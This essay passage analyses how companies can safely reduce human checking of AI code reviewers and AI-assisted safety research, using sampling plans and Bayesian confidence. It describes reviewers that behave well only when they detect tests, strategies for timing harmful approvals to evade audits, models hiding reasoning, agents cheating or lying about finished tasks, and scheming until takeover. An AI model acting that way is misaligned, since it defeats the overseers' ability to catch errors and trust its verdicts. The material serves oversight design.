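Unlike the Ariane software, which could not detect which rocket it was on, an AI reviewer may be able to detect whether a change is part of a test, whether a person will check its verdict and how much damage an error would do. If its behaviour depends on those clues, even a perfect record from tests or minor changes could provide no evidence of how it will perform on the reviews that matter most.

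Training may have made the model more thorough on work that resembles a test, without any intention to deceive. The more worrying possibility is that a model reviews well when it expects to be checked but lets a harmful change through when it expects to get away with it.

A longer clean record does not help to distinguish a reliable reviewer from one that recognises every test and performs well only then. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a reviewer is excellent when it detects a test but misses half of all serious defects otherwise. For simplicity, assume the only alternative is a reviewer that catches every serious defect. If the first reviewer recognises every test, both produce the same clean record, so the probability stays at 10% after 500 tests or five million.

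Tests help if the reviewer sometimes mistakes them for real work. Let π be the initial probability that the reviewer is conditional, *f* the share of serious defects it misses when it detects no test, and *d* the chance that it recognises a test. After it has caught the defects in *k* independent tests, the probability that it is conditional is

$$\frac{\pi\,[1-f(1-d)]^k}{\pi\,[1-f(1-d)]^k+1-\pi}$$

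With π at 10% and *f* at 50%, this gives:

| Chance that the reviewer recognises a test | After 10 passed tests | After 50 passed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.6% | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The third row assumes that the reviewer has a fresh 10% chance of being fooled each time. If all the tests share a clue, there may instead be a 90% chance that it recognises all of them and a 10% chance that it recognises none. In that case the probability never falls below 9.1%, however many tests the reviewer passes. Fifty tests made in different ways are therefore much stronger evidence than fifty from one generator.

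Testers can plant a defect in a routine change, but they can't easily stage a convincing high-stakes case, such as a chance to disable the company's monitoring of its AI agents. And if people checked every verdict while the company gathered the record, the record contains no reviews in which the AI's approval was final. A reviewer that can tell when its approval has become final, perhaps because its instructions mention its new authority, may behave differently from then on.

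### Unannounced audits and evidence from inside the model

The best practical response is to choose which changes to audit after the reviewer has decided. If auditors pick approved changes at random from real work, nothing in a change can reveal that it will be audited. The reviewer might still learn how often audits happen, but it can't behave well only on the changes that auditors will pick.

Audits of this kind can easily miss rare events. Suppose a reviewer knowingly lets through ten harmful changes among 100,000. A random audit of 1% of the changes has a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten, and an audit of 10% has a 65% chance. If auditors recognise only half of the harmful changes they read, the chances of discovery drop to 5% and 40%. Auditing more of the risky changes would help, unless the model under suspicion also assigns the risk ratings. The audit also comes after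 approval, so the harm may already have happened.

Evidence from inside the model might reveal a problem that its verdicts don't show. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had an AI system read the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and also exposed many cases of cheating. The same method can distinguish a reviewer that missed a defect from one that noticed it but didn't report it. In Caridad's study of code review, GPT-5.5's reasoning mentioned a deadlock that its review left out.

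However, a model may not write down everything that affects its verdict, and what it does write may be misleading. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, the model could stop writing it without changing its behaviour. An AI system that reads the reasoning can also miss things, especially if it shares blind spots with the model it is checking. METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions to judge whether the results were misleading, so some of its confidence depended on those answers being accurate. METR also expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

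Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on models' internal activity, so the probes don't depend on what a model writes. But a probe for deliberate silence would need examples of a reviewer noticing a defect and not reporting it, and a clean record provides none. Researchers could train a model to produce such examples, but they would then have to show that a probe trained on staged concealment also detects real concealment, just as testers have to show that results from planted defects apply to real ones.

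## Rules for handing over verification in stages

As the discussion of calibrated trust showed, checking an AI-approved change is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents on average exceeds the cost of the check, *c*. That average is *pgL*, where *p* is the share of approved changes with a harmful defect, *g* the share of those defects that a person would catch, and *L* the harm each one does. A cautious company uses the rule-of-three bound, 3/*n*, for *p*. After *n* approvals without a miss, and provided every miss comes to light, it can therefore drop the check once

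$$n > \frac{3\,g\,L}{c}$$

For a reviewer with 3,000 clean approvals, the bound is 0.1%. In this example, we assume a check takes 15 minutes and catches half of the misses.

| | Routine defect (a broken settings page) | Severe defect (a leak of customer data) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per defect | 20 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Loss per change from dropping the check | at most 36 seconds | up to 10 hours |
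| Clean approvals needed | 120 | 120,000 |
| The same, if only a fifth of misses surface | 600 | 600,000 |

The record is much longer than needed to justify dropping the check in the routine case, but it is still far too short in the severe one. This remains true for the severe case if the cautious upper bound is replaced with the expected rate of 1 in 3,002 from the uniform prior. At that rate, dropping the check would save 15 minutes per change but lose an average of 3.3 hours.

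If at most one miss in 100 is as serious as a leak of customer data, the loss falls to six minutes per change and the check is no longer worth the time it takes. A company that makes this argument needs other evidence for the figure of one in 100, such as tests of its risk classifier, because a record without misses can't support it.

The formula also leaves out the information that checks provide. Once people stop checking, the company learns about misses only from the damage they do, so it makes sense to keep checking some of the work even after checking all of it is no longer worthwhile.

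### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories have had a method for reducing inspection in stages since 1943, when the statistician Harold Dodge published his continuous sampling plan. Inspectors check every unit until they have seen *i* in a row without a defect. They then check only a random fraction *f*. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking every unit. According to *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), the plan is meant for "belt" production, in which each unit is either defective or not.

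For an AI reviewer, a unit is a change that the AI has approved, and an inspection is an audit. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the formulas. On average, a period of full inspection lasts

$$u = \frac{1-(1-p)^i}{p\,(1-p)^i}$$

units, and a period of sampling lasts *v* = 1/(*fp*) units. The average share inspected is therefore

$$F = \frac{u+fv}{u+v} = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

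and if inspectors fix or replace every defect they find, the share of units that leave defective is *p*(1 − *F*).

Suppose 0.5% of the AI's approvals are misses, with *i* = 300 and *f* = 0.1. On average, full auditing lasts about 700 changes and sampling lasts 2,000, of which people audit 200. People therefore audit about 900 of every 2,700 changes, or a third, and about 0.33% of changes go out with a defect.

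| Approved changes with a defect | Share audited | Defective after audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 0.33% |
| 0.7% | 48% | 0.37% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.31% |
| 2% | 98% | 0.04% |

The company doesn't need to know *p* in advance. A bad reviewer triggers so many audits that people catch most of its misses, and the share that gets through never averages more than 0.37%, whatever *p* is.

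This limit applies to the outgoing work, and reaching the sampling stage is little evidence of how good the reviewer is. Auditors restart the count after every miss, so any reviewer will eventually have 300 clean audits in a row. A reviewer with a miss rate of exactly 1% needs about 1,940 audits on average to do so. The rule of three therefore can't be used to conclude from such a run that the miss rate is below 1%.

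The plan also suits minor defects much better than serious ones. During sampling, each defect has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, so on average nine get through before auditors find one, however rare the defects are. Nine broken settings pages are a nuisance, but if the defects leak customer data, the company should stay at full checking or find another kind of protection.

### Faster and slower ways to relax

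Later statisticians changed Dodge's rules for switching, and small changes can matter a lot. Some plans have several levels, and inspectors check a smaller fraction at each level as they keep finding nothing. Suppose auditors cut the audited fraction to a tenth of its current value after every 300 clean audits, with no minimum, and return to full auditing when they find a miss. A reviewer that errs on 0.5% of approvals will get through 300 audits without a miss 22% of the time. That is often enough for long stretches of light auditing to cover nearly all approvals, so the audited share goes to zero in the long run.

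Hryniewicz also describes a much stricter plan, which Belyaev published in 1975. Each defect that inspectors find during full inspection adds *i* units to the number they still have to check. With *i* = 300 and a miss rate of 0.5%, each audit removes one unit from that number but adds 1.5 on average. The same reviewer therefore eventually ends up under full auditing permanently, whereas Dodge's plan audits a third of its work. A company that relaxes auditing in several steps should set a minimum audit rate and work out beforehand how much of a mediocre reviewer's work would end up being audited.

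The international standard ISO 2859-1 has rules for switching between levels of inspection when goods arrive in batches. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspectors move from normal to tightened inspection when they reject two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. They move from normal to reduced inspection when a running score reaches 30, and go back to normal after one rejected batch. If they reject five batches under tightened inspection, they stop inspecting until the supplier improves. For an AI reviewer, this last rule would mean losing the power to approve. Dodge's basic plan has no such rule, so a reviewer could alternate between full and partial auditing indefinitely.

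ISO (1999) describes tightened inspection as protection for the customer, while reduced inspection is an incentive that the responsible authority may choose to grant. The switching rules also need a long enough series of batches to work, so they can't be used for a reviewer whose model changes every few weeks.

Abraham Wald's sequential test is a more efficient way to decide when to switch. Inspectors check one item at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject. Suppose a company would accept a miss rate of 0.1% and wants to reject one of 1%, with about a 5% risk of error each way. It starts with a ratio of 1. After each audit, it multiplies the ratio by the probability of that result at a 1% miss rate divided by its probability at 0.1%. The company accepts the reviewer if the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it if the ratio reaches 19. It would accept a reviewer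 with no misses after 326 audits. One miss multiplies the ratio by about ten, which takes about 254 clean audits to undo, and two misses within the first 180 or so audits lead to rejection.

Wald's test keeps misses in the calculation instead of restarting the count after each one. The test can run for a long time if a reviewer's miss rate is between the two limits, so the scheme in *A New Sampling Method Base on Sequential Tests with Fixed Sample Size* (2024) sets a maximum number of items.

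### Assumptions that AI review breaks

Dodge assumed that inspectors recognise every defect they look at, but people who audit code don't, and this weakens the plan in two ways. If auditors spot only half of the misses they read, they will estimate a true miss rate of 0.5% as 0.25%. They then audit 19% of changes instead of 33%, and pass half of the defective ones they read. About 0.45% of changes still go out defective, so the audits remove only a tenth of the misses. A company should measure its auditors' recall with planted defects before it chooses *i* and *f*.

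Dodge also assumed that production is "in control", which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. With an AI reviewer, the first condition fails whenever the reviewer's model, its prompt or the author's model changes, and independence fails whenever the reviewer's misses cluster.

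Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without these conditions, though a different one. The share of defective units can then reach

$$\frac{1/f-1}{1/f+i}$$

With *f* = 0.1 and *i* = 300, this is 2.9%, about eight times the limit for a stable process. Hryniewicz cites White, who interprets this worst case as the work of an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. The demon sends only good units during full inspection and only bad ones during sampling. On average, nine bad units get through before inspectors catch the tenth, and the demon then sends 300 good ones before starting again.

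The worst case, which critics call unrealistic for a factory, is more plausible for code because an attacker, or an AI agent trying to get a harmful change approved, might notice how closely people are checking. The company can make this harder to notice by auditing after approval and keeping the current audit rate secret.

Misses that come close together do slightly less damage than misses spread evenly over time. Suppose 11 arrive in a row while people are auditing a tenth of the changes. On average, about six get through before an audit finds one and full auditing catches the rest. If the same 11 were spread out evenly, about seven would get through. A weakness that shows up only now and then, for instance in changes to one payment service, is harder to deal with. Auditors return to full checking, see 300 sound changes to other parts of the code, and cut back again before the next payment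 change arrives. A company can deal with this by running the plan separately for each repository or type of change, although each count then takes longer to reach 300.

### Confidence from limited operation

A plan that lets nine defects through before it reacts is unsuitable for harm that should never happen. In that case, a company may prefer to ask how much further it can let the reviewer run before the risk becomes unacceptable. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Developers start on a small scale, and each period without an accident justifies a limited further period of operation, which may be longer than the last.

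The method applies conservative Bayesian inference to the chance of no accident in the next stretch of operation. In its simplest version, the assessor states only a prior probability that the system will never cause an accident through a design fault. Whatever else might be true of the system, the past record then guarantees a certain confidence over a period *k* times as long as the past. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence this takes:

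| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

After 1,000 clean trips, someone who started out 82% confident can take another 1,000 at 95% confidence, while someone who started at 50% can take only 200 more. In the bottom row, the prior is almost as high as the confidence it supports, so the record adds almost nothing.

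A guaranteed 95% chance of avoiding an accident at each stage doesn't amount to 95% overall. If a company starts with 50% confidence in the system and each stage increases the total number of trips by a fifth, it needs 19 stages to get from 1,000 clean trips to 30,000. At the outset, the guaranteed chance of completing all 19 without an accident is only 54%. The stages limit how much operation has taken place when the first failure comes.

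When a fleet grows, its accident-free record supports confidence over a shorter calendar period. With a prior of 92% and a fleet of constant size, one year without an accident supports about five more at 95% confidence. If new cars join at a steady rate, it supports only about a year and a half. Bishop and colleagues also simulated a five-vehicle pilot that ran for two years before production began. When ten vehicles a month joined from the start of production, the period covered dropped to 10 months. When three a month joined for the first year and ten a month after that, it never fell below 15.4 months.

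The number of merged changes can grow much faster than a fleet of cars. If volume keeps growing at Anthropic's recent pace, about twelvefold in four months, a record that supports trusting the reviewer for five times as many changes as it contains will always be used up in just under three months, however long the record is. At a company where volume grows this fast, a reviewer's permission to approve changes by itself should expire after a fixed number of changes rather than on a set date.

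### What staged operation needs at the start

The method can't start from an empty record, because five times zero is still zero. The reviewer first has to do some work while people check every verdict. The assessor also needs real prior confidence, based on evidence such as tests with planted defects. Both the reviewer and the kind of work it does have to stay the same from one stage to the next.

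Strigini (2025) gives an example of how much a small doubt about the starting evidence can matter. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100 flights. The risk of an accident on a new model is then about 1 in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the chance that certification was wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of such errors.

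A short clean record is most useful against this kind of doubt. If the same numbers apply to an AI reviewer checking for ruinous changes, 500 clean reviews reduce the chance that it is a bad one from 10% to 0.07%, and the risk on the next review falls to about 1 in 135,000. If bad reviewers instead failed once in 10,000 reviews, 500 clean reviews would barely reduce the chance that this is one of them.

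A complex system built on machine learning is unlikely to be faultless, so Bishop and colleagues use prior confidence that its failure rate is below some very low limit. They treat this as equivalent to confidence that the system has no faults, for as long as the limit adds almost nothing to the risk. In their example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence in the next stage. Each clean stretch then justifies another three times as long, but the approximation holds only for about the first million kilometres.

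For an AI reviewer that makes at most one ruinous miss in a million reviews, the equivalent is about 10,000 reviews. A team that merges 100 changes a day would take more than three months to reach that number, while Anthropic at its September pace would take eight hours. To go further, a company needs better evidence of whether ruinous misses are that rare, from continued testing alongside the live work.

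A single accident removes all the confidence the method provides. Bishop and colleagues think this is right for an early serious accident, which would be a strong sign that the prior was wrong. Losing all confidence over a broken settings page would be absurd. A company can therefore use a plan like Dodge's for ordinary defects and staged limits for ruinous ones, on the same reviewer at the same time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that aviation already works a little like staged limits, because certifying a new aircraft type requires confidence in only about the first six months of a small fleet. Those months then support confidence in the next six, with more aircraft.

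### Audits that don't share the reviewer's blind spots

All these plans fail if the auditor misses the same errors as the reviewer, because the audits then look clean despite those errors. The auditor should therefore be a model from another family, or a person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict.

Both conditions are harder to meet than they appear. Zietsman used Amazon's coding assistant Q as one of four AI reviewers and found that it ran on a Claude model, so a tool from another company doesn't always use a different model family. In an early run, Google's Gemini searched the computer's files and read the specifications that contained the answers. An AI auditor with access to the repository could find the first reviewer's comments the same way, so the company has to keep the verdict and its reasoning where the auditor can't read them. None of Zietsman's four reviewers knew the medical billing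 rule, so some audits should still go to people with specialist knowledge.

People should audit more when the author and the reviewer are models from the same family. The reviewer described earlier catches 90% of defects in human code and 50% in code by its own model. If 1% of changes contain a defect, it lets one through in 0.1% of human changes and 0.5% of its own model's. With a 15-minute check that catches half of these misses, checking every human change saves time overall if a missed defect wastes more than 500 hours. For changes by the reviewer's own model, the threshold is 100 hours. The company should also track the reviewer's clean record separately for each kind of author, because otherwise a good run on human code would reduce the auditing of AI code.

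Auditors will want to look hardest at risky changes, but they also need a random sample of the rest and must weight the results to account for the different audit rates. Suppose an AI approves 1,000 risky changes and 9,000 routine ones. People audit half of the risky changes and find five misses, then audit 2% of the routine ones and find one. Each miss found among the risky changes represents two, and the one found among the routine changes represents 50, so the estimated total is 60. Without weighting, six misses in 680 audits would scale up to about 88. The estimate of 60 is shaky because 50 of those misses are extrapolated from one finding. It also counts only misses that auditors recognise. If they find 60% of planted defects, the better estimate is 100.

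When an audit finds a miss, people should return to full auditing and also search the changes already approved by the AI for the same mistake, since the AI may have missed it more than once.

### A partial restart after a model change

The strictest rule starts a new model with an empty record, and the loosest lets it inherit the old model's entire record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) look for a rule between the two in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of driving, down from 14%. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic situations, and wants to claim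 that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000.

After 200 clean situations in the new season and no data from the old one, the guaranteed confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean situations from the old season raises it to about 89.9%, the same effect as adding about 120 from the new season. Further driving in the old season adds progressively less.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so nobody should use the ratio of 1,000 to 120 for a new model. An update may be harder to judge than a change of season, because there is no equivalent of weather statistics to show whether the new model is better. But a company can run both versions on the same planted defects. If the new version catches all 300 defects that the old one caught, the company can be 95% confident that the new one misses at most 1% of the defects of those kinds that the old one would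 catch.

That would justify a shorter period of full auditing after an upgrade, but not skipping it. The company should start over if the comparison finds new misses, or if the author's model changed at the same time, because it would have no earlier record of that pairing. Changing the two models a few weeks apart makes it easier to see which one caused a problem.

### Reviews of AI safety research

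Every rule so far works only if someone can eventually tell whether an approval was right, and in some AI safety research nobody can. For example, an AI reviewer might have to judge whether a set of experiments shows that a new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the reviewer is wrong, people may find out only after they have deployed the model.

Suppose the AI's verdicts on such questions are wrong 5% of the time and its auditors recognise only one wrong verdict in 50. The auditors would see an error rate of 0.1%. With the same settings as before, Dodge's plan would have them audit 13% of the verdicts, and almost every error would get through.

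There is still a serious case for handing over this work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that safely automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is very important, that "we have a real shot" at it, and that there are many ways to fail. Making much more capable AI safe may take more thinking, in less time, than people can supply. Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith would begin with empirical research, where experiments give feedback and people can judge the results more easily. The AI could then help with conceptual questions, which are harder to check.

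Joshua Clymer argues in a related paper, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), that safety researchers should aim to safely replace themselves with AI agents rather than work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. People would then need to establish only that the first agents to take over deserve that trust. This is a smaller task and closer to what people can test, but the plan relies heavily on that one judgment being right.

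*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a staged plan inspired by both proposals. In the plan, people first confirm that an AI agent isn't scheming. That agent then helps produce the evidence that its successor isn't scheming, and each later agent does the same for the next. People hand over more of the research each time. The hope is that each increase in ability is small enough for the previous agent to assess.

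Handing over verification in stages resembles the staged operation of self-driving cars, except that a crash is visible. If each of ten assessments in a chain independently had a 95% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time, and there might be no sign of which one had failed.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much of the work consists of judgments that people get systematically wrong, such as how far an experiment on one model applies to another. Agents trained on those judgments will learn to make the errors that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to check for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model.

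Their objection about combining evidence is the most closely related to AI review. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each suggesting that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose the odds start even and each paper is twice as likely to appear if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and show nothing. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times as high, although no single paper overstated its result.

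Other critics doubt that feedback will ever be good enough. In a LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter points out that revenue can show whether research into more capable AI has worked, and that researchers who fail can try again. Alignment research depends on fallible human judgment, and some failures are permanent, so capabilities research, the more dangerous kind, may be easier to automate. Carlsmith also discusses a critic who expects agents trained for human approval to produce good-looking work until they can take over. Developers can't train against that failure because once it happens, it is too late to correct.

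Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make systematic errors too, so they need to show that the agents' errors are harder to find. Their evidence for this is still thin. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of attempts. Those results show that agents will pass off bad work as good, but the researchers running the tests could see that it was bad, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. The argument about shared assumptions is stronger, because thousands of papers from copies of one model are almost bound to have more in common than the same number from separate research groups.

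Carlsmith's order of work looks right given these objections. AI can take over tasks that have a clear test of success, such as running an experiment or proving a theorem, on much the same terms as routine code. Even there, people should keep checking the choices the AI makes within the task. An agent searching for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that such choices affect the larger conclusion.

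For the harder judgments, they propose tests in which somebody knows the answer. Researchers could see whether non-specialists with AI help correctly answer questions that only specialists can judge. They could also use research completed after the model's training data ends, or have one team plant errors in a collection of papers for another to find. A reviewer that did badly would clearly not be ready, but a good result would be harder to interpret because the questions that matter most concern models more capable than any that people have been able to check.

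When people catch almost none of the AI's errors, the rule for dropping a check gives a strange result. Because *g* is close to zero, dropping the human check loses almost nothing. But the rule only compares approving a model with and without a human check. When neither the AI nor a person can tell whether the model is safe, the company can also withhold approval until somebody finds a better test.
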